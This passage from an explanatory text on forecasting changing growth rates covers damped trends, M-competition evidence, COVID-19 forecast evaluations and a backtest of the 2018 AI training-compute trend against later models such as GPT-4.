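Hendry's example is the Banking Act of 1984, which allowed British banks to pay interest on chequing accounts and so made it more attractive to keep money in them. A model estimated before the change measured the cost of holding money by the interest rate available elsewhere, and left out the interest that the accounts now paid.

Hendry compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts of growth in inflation-adjusted money over the 20 quarters from mid-1984 to mid-1989. The errors are in percentage points.

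| Forecast | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Old model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Model with the corrected interest rate | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Corrected model, differenced | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Latest growth rate repeated | under 0.001 | 2.3 |
| Average growth of the last four quarters | −0.07 | 1.8 |

The old model forecast a large fall in money holdings during the largest sustained rise on record. Differencing removed most of its average error. Differencing lowered the typical error of the wrong version of the model by about 3 points and raised that of the right version by 0.7 points, leaving both at 1.8. The four-quarter average did as well as the differenced models without using any economic theory.

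The two models used the actual interest rate and inflation of the quarter they were forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have. When Hendry forecast those too, the corrected model's typical error rose from 1.1 to 1.6. This is also a single episode with a large, well-understood break, so it shows that the devices can work but not how often they are worth using.

### Damped trends

The methods so far decide how much to change the growth rate after each observation. But they all extend the resulting rate unchanged, however far ahead the forecast looks. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a factor φ to Holt's method that shrinks the trend with each period ahead. The forecast for h periods ahead becomes

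level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × rate

If φ is 1, this is Holt's ordinary method, and if φ is 0, the forecast is flat. If φ is between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ), so the forecast levels off. When the level and rate are in logarithms, the quantity itself also levels off. With φ at 0.9, it approaches the value that nine more periods of growth at the current rate would produce, and with φ at 0.8, the value that four would produce.

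The table applies this to the twelve-quarter series, starting from its last value of 7.4 and a growth rate of 0.30.

| φ | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 20 quarters ahead | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 24.5 | 81 | 2,981 | none |
| 0.95 | 21.3 | 50 | 286 | 2,208 |
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 34 | 79 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 20 | 24 | 24.5 |

The choice between 0.95 and 0.9 makes only a modest difference to the forecast over four quarters, but changes it by a factor of 3.6 over twenty. Twelve observations are hardly enough to determine which value is right.

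A forecaster who expects growth to slow but not stop can shrink the rate towards a long-run average instead of towards zero. With φ = 0.8 and the whole-period average of 0.167 as the long-run rate, the forecast for four quarters ahead is 19.7, and the forecasts never level off. The forecaster then has to choose the long-run rate, which again means deciding how much old data to use.

### Evidence from the M-competition

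The best-known early test of such methods is the M-competition, named after its organiser, Spyros Makridakis. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes the test, which used 1,001 series from companies, industries, national economies and population statistics. Experts used 24 methods to forecast the last part of each series without seeing it. They forecast up to 6 years ahead for yearly series, 8 quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones. They applied three of the most elaborate methods to only a sample of 111 series.

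No method was best for every kind of data. Holt's method projects a trend, while single exponential smoothing smooths the level and forecasts a flat line. Among the methods that covered all 1,001 series, the trend helped Holt's rank on average 1.04 places higher than single smoothing on yearly data and 0.27 places higher on quarterly data, but Holt's ranked 0.15 places lower on monthly data. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that statistically sophisticated methods lose their advantage when a series is very random, as monthly data and data on individual firms often are.

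Weighting recent data more heavily also helped. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, compares the competition's results for exponential smoothing and for moving averages, which weight all the periods in a window equally. On 68 monthly series, the median error was 9.0% with smoothing and 13.4% with moving averages. On 20 yearly series, it was 11.5% with smoothing and 13.9% with moving averages, but the whole advantage came from forecasts one to three years ahead.

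Gardner and McKenzie ran their damped method on the same 1,001 series, choosing φ for each series from its past values. The table gives the average absolute error in percent, with the median in brackets.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Ordinary Holt's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 (4.2) | 8.7 (4.5) |
| 4 | 13.0 (7.2) | 14.1 (6.9) |
| 8 | 17.7 (9.0) | 20.0 (9.5) |
| 12 | 16.7 (9.3) | 19.9 (10.2) |
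| 18 | 21.7 (11.9) | 24.8 (13.0) |
| All lead times | 16.2 (8.4) | 18.1 (8.8) |

Damping reduced the average error by about a tenth overall. The median error fell by less, and rose slightly for forecasts four periods ahead, so much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding a few very large errors. The results beyond eight periods come only from monthly series, so those forecasts extend at most a year and a half ahead.

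The choice of starting level and trend can matter more than damping. In the original competition, these came from running Holt's method backwards through the data, which often gave negative starting forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie used a regression line instead. That change alone cut the average error of the ordinary method from 22.9% to 18.1%.

Choosing separate smoothing shares for each lead time has shown little benefit. Makridakis and colleagues tried this for Holt's method and found no significant difference. Armstrong cites a study of 25 monthly series in which separate shares improved the forecasts at one of eight lead times and made them worse at six.

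### Is it worth correcting the growth rate?

Inder and Snyder tested how much Holt's second correction contributes, using 51 non-seasonal series from the competition. They compared the full method with a version in which b is 0, so that growth is constant and only the level responds to misses. The table gives the median error in percent for both versions and for an ordinary straight line fitted to the whole record, which makes neither correction.

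| Periods ahead | Fitted straight line | Level corrected, constant growth | Level and growth corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 19.0 | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| 18 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 24.4 |

Up to eight periods ahead, correcting the level reduced the error a great deal, and correcting growth as well made little consistent difference. For about half of the series, the two versions were equally accurate, largely because the value of b that best fitted the past was zero. For the rest, correcting both level and growth was more often the more accurate method at most lead times up to eight. Inder and Snyder conclude that structural change often affects the level of business and economic series without necessarily affecting their growth.

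The sample is small, and the results for 12 and 18 periods ahead come from only 17 monthly series. It also provides little evidence about what happens when growth changes as drastically as in the twelve-quarter example. In that example, if the new rate lasts, keeping the rate at 0.10 gives a forecast for four quarters ahead that is less than half the actual value. The study does support testing whether b = 0 would have worked in the past before adding a correction to the growth rate.

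### How conservative to be about trends

Armstrong advises forecasters to be conservative when they are uncertain. For a growing series, this can mean adding a constant amount each period instead of a constant percentage, or damping the trend, more heavily at longer lead times. The twelve-quarter series rose by 1.9 in its last quarter. Adding 1.9 each quarter for four more quarters gives 15.0, compared with 24.5 if the growth rate stays at 0.30.

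Armstrong's advice extends to changes in the growth rate. He reviewed eight studies of forecasts with an acceleration term, which improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in five. In a separate comparison of 98 yearly sales series, curves containing the square of time were especially inaccurate. Armstrong acknowledges that the eight studies did not cover situations where one would expect acceleration to help, such as the early stages of a new product. The studies therefore support leaving out such terms by default, but they are weak evidence about a series with a known reason to speed up.

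Armstrong gives more weight to the cause of a trend than to its recent shape. Petrol prices in the United States rose sharply from 1979 to 1981, and a method that weighted recent data heavily would have forecast a further rise. Armstrong attributes the rise to collusion among oil producers, which economists generally expect to break down. For a long-range forecast made in 1981, he would first have capped the prices of those three years at the highest price of the previous ten years.

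The main objection to damping is that it underpredicts growth that lasts. Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system FORSYS, one of the methods in the M-competition, damped the trend in every series. It had good median errors, but Gardner and McKenzie found that its forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend, and that a few errors were extremely large. Their own method partly avoids this because it estimates φ from the data and can set it close to 1. It damped only about 20% of the yearly series, compared with more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones.

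Correcting the forecast after each miss doesn't solve the problem if φ stays too low. Suppose growth continues at 0.30 per quarter, and the forecaster uses φ = 0.9 and b = 0.3 and starts each forecast from the latest observation. Damping lowers the estimated rate every quarter, and the correction raises it again. These effects balance when the forecast for the next quarter's growth is 0.22, which is 0.08 too low. Every forecast for eight quarters ahead is then 68% below the actual value, no matter how long the growth has lasted.

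The evidence for damping also comes from conditions that favour it more than exponential growth would. Gardner and McKenzie applied their method to data in ordinary units, where an undamped trend adds the same amount each period, so its percentage growth rate already falls. Constant growth of 10% per period would have required a φ of 1.10, but they limited φ to at most 1 because they thought higher values were probably too dangerous for automatic forecasting. Their results show that straight lines often overshoot, which suggests that exponential curves would overshoot even more on the same data. But they did not test damping on logarithms, and most of their series were monthly business and economic data with erratic trends.

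## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed

The COVID-19 pandemic is probably the best-documented test of forecasting when the growth rate is changing. Health authorities reported cases and deaths daily, growth rates rose and fell within weeks, and dozens of teams published forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

One of these teams included two of the economists behind the robust devices described in the previous section. *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2020) describes the forecasts that the team put online from mid-March 2020. The forecasts used only each country's recent data, with no assumptions about how the virus spreads or whether lockdowns work.

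### How the Oxford forecasts worked

The team forecast the cumulative number of confirmed cases and of deaths in each country, in five steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the series (after adding one, because zero has no logarithm) and cut the record into overlapping windows.
2. In each window, fit a straight line that could bend at any date. A selection algorithm keeps only the bends that the data support.
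3. Average the fitted lines from all the windows to get a flexible trend.
4. Forecast the trend in two ways and average the results. The first forecast treats the trend like an ordinary economic series. The second applies the same forecasting method to the daily changes in the trend, which are growth rates, and adds them up.
5. Forecast the remaining irregular movements separately and add them back.

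In the version the team used most, the lines in step 2 describe how the growth rate changes from day to day, so the trend can bend quickly. The averaging in step 4 limits this flexibility. On their own, the first forecast was too cautious for an epidemic and the second followed the trend too strongly. Castle and colleagues concede that a simple average may seem ad hoc, but they found it effective.

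They also published a second forecast for comparison. It was the average of eight forecasts from data ending on the latest day and on each of the three days before, with the average shifted to start from the last observed value. If the two published forecasts differed a lot, growth might have changed suddenly in the last few days, and it was hard to know which forecast to trust.

The team usually issued new forecasts every other day, so when growth changed, it could soon start correcting the trend with new data.

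### The first forecasts

The first forecasts used data up to 16 March 2020. The table shows how they did for confirmed cases.

| Region | Cases on 16 March | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,543 | 10,000 around 25 or 26 March | 9,529 on 25 March, 11,658 on 26 March |
| European Union | almost 60,000 | 250,000 around 25 March | 252,770 on 26 March |
| United States | 4,632 | 79,700 on 26 March | 83,836 on 26 March |

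British cases grew at a rate of about 0.20 a day over this period, doubling every three and a half days. If the team had misjudged that rate by 0.02, its forecast for ten days ahead would have been off by about a fifth. American cases doubled every 2.4 days, and the team forecast them using only the second forecast from step 4, without the averaging. This worked well here, but it did not become part of the routine method.

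The death forecasts from the same date were less consistently accurate. They were extremely accurate for Italy and good for the European Union, but far too high for the United Kingdom and far too low for the United States. Both countries had recorded few deaths by then, so the estimated trends were based on very little data.

The method also kept forecasting growth in China after the epidemic there had ended, because the flexibility that let it capture the early exponential growth also made it retain some of that trend. The team expected the same problem elsewhere once growth slowed, and prepared a version for that stage in which one of the two averaged forecasts uses only the last eight days of the trend.

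### The comparison with Imperial College

Imperial College London published weekly forecasts of deaths from 8 April 2020, combining three or four epidemiological models. Castle and colleagues compared these with their own forecasts for the same countries and weeks, 104 in all. The table gives the errors as a percentage of each week's deaths.

| Week ending | Forecasts | Imperial, average absolute error | Oxford, average absolute error | Imperial, average bias | Oxford, average bias |
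|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 April | 29 | 75% | 41% | 69% too high | 26% too low |
| 11 April | 23 | 91% | 31% | 87% too high | 2% too high |
| 18 April | 24 | 35% | 30% | 31% too high | 12% too high |
| 25 April | 28 | 33% | 27% | 20% too high | 8% too high |

Oxford's forecasts were much better in the first two rows and slightly better in the last two. When Castle and colleagues measured the errors in deaths instead of percentages, the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate in the last two weeks. Percentage errors also penalise high forecasts more than low ones, since a forecast of twice the actual number has an error of 100% and a forecast of half the number has an error of 50%. This puts Imperial at a disadvantage, because its forecasts were too high on average throughout.

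Both teams could be badly wrong when growth slowed. For the week ending 11 April, Imperial forecast 13,900 British deaths and Oxford 8,457, and the actual number was 5,562. Two weeks later, both overestimated American deaths by about 18,000.

The Oxford and Imperial forecasts were also too confident. Oxford's intervals were meant to contain 80% of outcomes but contained only 60%, and Imperial's were meant to contain 95% but contained only 65%.

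Castle and colleagues scored their own method and chose the rival and the error measures. But Imperial published its forecasts for the weeks up to 4 April only after the outcomes were known, so the timing should not have put it at a disadvantage. The journal version, *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2020), claims only to have forecast better than "some epidemiological models in the earlier stages of the pandemic".

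### Against a larger field

A much larger set of forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, an archive that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the Hub combined the models' predictions into a single *ensemble* forecast.

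The Oxford forecasts didn't qualify for the Hub because they extended only a week ahead. In *Modeling and forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic time-series data*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021) therefore made their own comparison, ranking their one-week-ahead forecasts for US states among the Hub's models by median percentage error.

| Target and period | Oxford's rank | Oxford's median error | Ensemble's rank | Ensemble's median error | Outcomes outside Oxford's 80% interval |
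|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, May to July 2020 | 4th of 16 | 1.87% | 3rd | 1.72% | 15% |
| Deaths, August 2020 to January 2021 | 11th of 30 | 0.97% | 1st | 0.85% | 30% |
| Cases, August 2020 to January 2021 | 19th of 29 | 1.34% | 8th | 0.94% | 34% |

These errors look small because they are percentages of the cumulative total, most of which the forecaster already knows. In the comparison with Imperial, Oxford's error for the week to 25 April was 27% of that week's deaths but only 7% of all deaths up to that date.

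A purely statistical method was therefore competitive for deaths, at least early on, and about average for cases. The ensemble did better in all three comparisons. From August on, most of the outcomes that fell outside Oxford's intervals were above the upper limit.

### Errors in the data

Forecasting was difficult partly because the reported numbers did not always reflect the epidemic. Chile revised its count in June 2020 but did not at first correct the figures for earlier days, so the data seemed to show a sudden jump in cases, and the Oxford method forecast a steep rise in response. In Britain, a spreadsheet error left almost 16,000 cases out of the count in late September and early October 2020. When officials added them back over two days, an estimate of the virus's spread that had been falling rose steeply.

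Weekly reporting patterns caused a more regular error. Doornik and colleagues compared their forecasts of Brazilian deaths with those of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, which at the time ignored the day of the week. Its forecasts that began on a Monday started from the weekly low and were consistently too low, while those that began on a Thursday started from a high and were too high. Re-anchoring on a single observation has this drawback, but allowing for the weekly pattern largely removes it. Doornik's team had also left the pattern out until July 2020, because it was not visible at first and nobody expected it.

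### Turning points

The Hub's own evaluations give a better idea of how forecasts behave when growth changes direction. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) studied 28 models that forecast weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Many of these researchers had built the models, and the Hub's team built the ensemble, so the evaluation was not fully independent, but the Hub had archived every forecast before the outcome was known.

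The baseline for comparison repeats the latest week's deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes. Over the whole period, the ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, on a score that accounts for both the accuracy and the width of the intervals. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. Some of the best individual models simulated transmission, and others mostly extended trends.

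In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Damped forecasts make the same errors, because damping makes any predicted rise or fall fade quickly. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals.

Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts for one to four weeks ahead in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% as cases climbed in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Only seven teams beat the baseline for states and territories. The baseline always predicts a flat trend, but it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling because its intervals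 were wider.

Lopez and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. Forecasts of a clear rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, so the forecasters often recognised the growth but expected it to continue just as it was about to stop. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures. In the last set it posted, the reported number was outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every lead time.

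One likely reason deaths were easier to forecast than cases is that people test positive before they die, so a rise in cases is an early sign of a rise in deaths. Most of the death models used case data. Case forecasters had no equally clear early sign, and error correction can't provide one.

European results were similar. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, whose first forecasts were made in October 2020, found that intervals were again too narrow overall. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases they did so only at shorter lead times. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) found that turning points in cases were very hard to predict in early 2021, though two models that simulated individual people were rare exceptions.

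Choosing a method only by how well it did at turning points would be a mistake. Cramer and colleagues warn that such a test can reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, even in the many weeks when nothing changes. Forecasters can't know in advance which weeks will be turning points.

Error also grew with lead time. On average, the Hub's death forecasts for four weeks ahead had 76% more error than those for one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead for all states, the error at twenty weeks was about three to four times that of a one-week forecast.

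### Modelling the decline of the growth rate

An epidemic can't grow exponentially forever, because it eventually runs out of people to infect. A forecaster can account for this by using an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. The two best-known S-curves differ in how the growth rate declines.

A *logistic curve* has the equation

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−r × (t − m)))

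where L is the final level, r is the growth rate at the very start, and m is the date when the series reaches half of L. The growth rate at any time is r × (1 − y/L), so it falls in proportion to how much of the final level the series has already reached. New cases peak at the halfway point.

In a *Gompertz curve*, the growth rate falls by the same proportion each period. If g(t) is the growth rate and d is the speed of its decline, then

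g(t) = g(0) × exp(−d × t)

y(t) = L × exp(−g(t)/d)

The logarithm of the growth rate then falls in a straight line. New cases peak when the growth rate has fallen to d, and the total is then about 37% of its final level. A damped trend on logarithms follows the same kind of path, with φ = exp(−d).

A fixed S-curve still assumes that the decline will continue as it began, but a lockdown can speed it up and a new variant can reverse it. To allow for this, *Deep Learning Models for Early Detection and Prediction* (2020) lets the growth rate of a logistic curve change at certain dates. Harvey and Kattuman's *Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves with Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus* instead lets the trend in the logarithm of the growth rate change continuously.

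### The dynamic Gompertz model

Ashby, Harvey and colleagues, in *Forecasting epidemic trajectories*, explain the version of this idea based on the Gompertz curve and provide software for it. They measure the growth rate g(t) as the day's new cases divided by the previous cumulative total. The *dynamic Gompertz model* is then

ln g(t) = level(t) + noise

level(t) = level(t−1) + slope(t−1)

slope(t) = slope(t−1) + shock

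The shocks change the slope, so the growth rate can start to fall faster, fall more slowly or rise. Without them, the slope stays constant and the model gives an ordinary Gompertz curve with d equal to minus the slope. Growth is exponential when the slope is zero and faster than exponential when it is positive.

The forecaster estimates the level and the slope with a *Kalman filter*, which corrects both after each day's forecast error. On a long record without weekly patterns, this is the same as applying Holt's method to the logarithm of the growth rate. The sizes of the corrections depend on the ratio of the variance of the shocks to that of the noise. Ashby and colleagues usually set this ratio at 0.005, based on experience. With that ratio, the filter eventually moves the level by about 31% of each error and the slope by about 6%.

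To make a forecast, they extend the line, convert it back into daily growth rates and add up the cases day by day. The model also gives a date for the peak. New cases grow at a rate of about g plus the slope, so if the slope is −d, they peak after

ln(g/d) / d

days. For example, if the total is growing at 0.20 a day and that rate is falling by about 5% a day, the peak is 28 days away.

Ashby and colleagues tested the model on Gauteng, a province of South Africa. They used data up to 19 April 2021, at the start of the province's third wave. The forecasts of daily new cases had an average absolute error of 13.9% over the first seven days and 27% over fourteen.

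This model handles a new wave badly because the cumulative total still includes cases from earlier waves. New cases are at first small compared with that total, so the measured growth rate starts low and climbs as the wave builds. The model then estimates a positive slope and so predicts no peak. Ashby and colleagues solve this by resetting both the cumulative total and the slope to zero near the start of the wave, so that the model begins again with exponential growth. They restart the model once the estimated slope has risen two standard errors above zero, and backdate the restart to the day the slope first became positive.

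The rule gave a restart date of 21 April for Gauteng. The table shows the average absolute errors of forecasts from 25 June 2021, when the peak was near.

| Forecast period | Without restarting | With restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| 14 days | 41.9% | 20.2% |

Restarting halved the two-week error, but the model's developers chose this worked example and settled on the rule through experiments. They don't compare the results with a simpler forecast. They also identified the start of the wave from slope estimates that use later data, so a forecaster in early May might have recognised it later than the rule suggests.

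### Why the plateau is hard to locate

An S-curve gives a final level as well as a forecast for next week, but the data determine the two with very different precision. Rearranging the Gompertz equation gives

L = y(t) × exp(g(t)/d)

The speed of decline, d, is in the exponent, so a small error in d can change L enormously. Suppose the total is growing at 0.20 a day. The table shows the forecasts for different values of d, with totals as multiples of today's.

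| d | Total in 1 week | Total in 4 weeks | Days until new cases peak | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 20 | 28 | 55 |
| 0.04 | 3.4 | 29 | 40 | 148 |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 44 | 63 | 786 |

The forecasts for next week are within 10% of each other, but the final totals differ by a factor of 14. Two weeks of data aren't enough to choose between the three values of d. If each day's measured growth rate has an independent error of about 20%, the estimate of d after fourteen days has a standard error of 0.013. The final total becomes less uncertain as growth slows. Once the growth rate has fallen to 0.05, the same three values of d give final totals of 2.7, 3.5 and 5.3 times the current total.

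Logistic curves have the same problem. If two epidemics both have 1,000 cases and an r of 0.20 a day, but final levels of 100,000 and 1,000,000, then after a week the first has 3,935 cases and the second 4,043. Ordinary reporting errors would easily hide that difference.

Using an epidemiological model doesn't avoid the difficulty if the forecaster has to estimate everything from the case counts. Castle and colleagues demonstrated this with the *SIR model*, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, infectious or removed (recovered or dead). If β is the contact rate, S/N is the susceptible share of the population and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die, then

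growth rate of infectious people = β × S/N − γ

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the growth rate is close to β − γ. Many combinations of β, γ and the number of susceptible people therefore fit the early data about equally well, although they imply epidemics of very different sizes.

Castle and colleagues fitted the SIR model to British case counts and plotted its forecasts for 20 March to 5 April 2020 alongside their own. They concluded that the SIR forecasts gave very little guidance even about short-term movements. Their own forecasts can't produce an S-shape over a long period, but they did better in the early stages and could follow the slowdown as it happened. The comparison covers only the simplest SIR model, with all its parameters estimated from one series. Epidemiologists usually use richer models and take some parameter values from other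 evidence.

Long-range forecasts by established institutions also went badly wrong. Doornik and colleagues plotted death forecasts for Brazil and the United Kingdom by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and for Brazil by Los Alamos. Many were far from the outcomes, and the published intervals did not reflect errors of that size. IHME had adopted logistic and similar curves, which *"Back to the future" projections for COVID-19 surges* describes as less suitable for longer-term forecasts because they don't model what drives infections. But Doornik and colleagues attribute the errors to unanticipated events and responses, so the choice of curve may not be the main cause.

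In earlier outbreaks, too, the final number of cases became clear only late. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to the second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where the turning point came on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated maximum was 223 cases, with an interval from 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271. Only from the end of May did it settle near 250, just above the first interval. The method could detect the turning point only a week after it happened.

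*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports the same pattern for the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Estimates of the final size settled once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Before then, information other than case counts could help. The mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably came before May. When the researchers fixed its date in advance, the estimates settled as they added data. The estimates were closer to the figure from the complete record when the assumed date was closer to the real one.

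## AI training compute: a fast trend that slowed

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write the totals in scientific notation, so 2e25 FLOP means 2 × 10^25 operations. Its growth is limited by how much money, hardware and electricity a developer can put into one model. This limit is looser than the one on an epidemic, which eventually runs out of people to infect.

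OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. Enough time has passed to check how accurate a forecast extending that trend would have been.

### Measuring training compute

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways. They can multiply the operations needed for each training example by the number of examples. Or they can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips reach, which OpenAI usually assumed to be a third.

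The first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the growth of deep learning, and the second gives 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.) OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure the 300,000-fold growth it found between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that taught itself to play Go.

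### Which models to count

The choice of models makes more difference. OpenAI fitted its line to 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail. Not all of them were the largest of their day. For example, DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet, although it came later.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers had to rely more on their own judgement when choosing systems from 2020 onwards. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from then on.

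"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also separates out 16 unusually large models from late 2015 onwards, starting with AlphaGo. Compute for this group doubled only every 9.9 months, with an interval from 7.7 to 17.1 months. But the researchers first picked the group by eye and then chose a threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

Splitting the record by date can also make growth look faster in each part than in the whole. Sevilla and colleagues fitted one line to the models from AlexNet to the end of 2017 and another to the models since, and got doubling times of 3.7 and 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months. It is slower because the first line ends at about 1e21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower. This gap is probably there because the database holds twice as many models from the later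 period and many of them are small.

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It found strong evidence that growth in the training compute of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest when released, had slowed around 2018. The interval for the date of the slowdown runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI prefers to leave out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate since the slowdown from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

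Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page, now lists training compute for the largest language models as growing 5x a year since 2020. The table compares the estimates.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
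| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Same, without the two AlphaGo programs | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

### The backtest

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's study, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled 19.1 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 570,000 to 9e28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2e25 FLOP, so this forecast is about 4,600 times too high.

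This error is far larger than any plausible mistake in measuring either model. The error is also sensitive to small changes in the rate. OpenAI's post, as quoted by AI Impacts, originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and with that figure the forecast is 3,100 times too high.

With growth of 5x a year, the forecast from AlphaGo Zero is 1e27 FLOP, still 49 times too high. The remaining error comes from the starting point. The table shows the result of starting instead from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, which took about 3e23 FLOP to train.

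| Starting point | Doubling every 3.4 months | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4,600 times too high | 49 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 14 times too high | 1.3 times too high |

AlphaGo Zero was about 55 times above the trend line in October 2017. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the 3.4-month line to the release of GPT-3 and got 20,000 petaflop/s-days. Working back from that figure puts the line at about 34 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. Extending the line itself to March 2023 gives a forecast 80 times too high, while starting from AlphaGo Zero gives one 4,600 times too high. Starting from the last observation helped in the life-expectancy forecasts, but it made this forecast much worse because the last observation was an outlier.

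The starting point also explains why people disagreed about whether the trend had ended. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier, so growth since AlphaGo Zero had almost stopped. GPT-3 was below the trend line by a factor of five or six, and Lohn and Musser could still write that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted".

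The 5x rate benefits from hindsight, since Epoch AI estimated it from data that include GPT-4. Epoch AI also calculated the growth in training compute that a forecaster would have found in mid-2020, which was 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP. The first is 2.6 times too low for GPT-4 and the second is 3.3 times too high.

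A forecaster could also have gone wrong by trusting the slowdown too much. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to large-scale models that ended at 8e23 FLOP in early 2022, with a doubling time of 9.9 months. Extending that line by a year gives 2e24 FLOP, but GPT-4 used ten times as much.

### Why the fast rate could not last

Training compute equals the money spent on a run times the operations each dollar buys, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of spending and price-performance. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than compute was growing, so the rest of the growth had to come from higher spending.

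Carey did this calculation in July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which multiplies compute by ten in just under a year, and assumed the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs, and took $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. Costs would reach that level in 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP could keep the trend going for five or six years, and a breakthrough in specialised hardware might add three or four more.

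OpenAI had acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected five more years of it, which Carey called "a bold prediction". In another reply, *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel objected that many people took the data as a sign that extremely capable systems would come sooner, when one could easily read it the opposite way.

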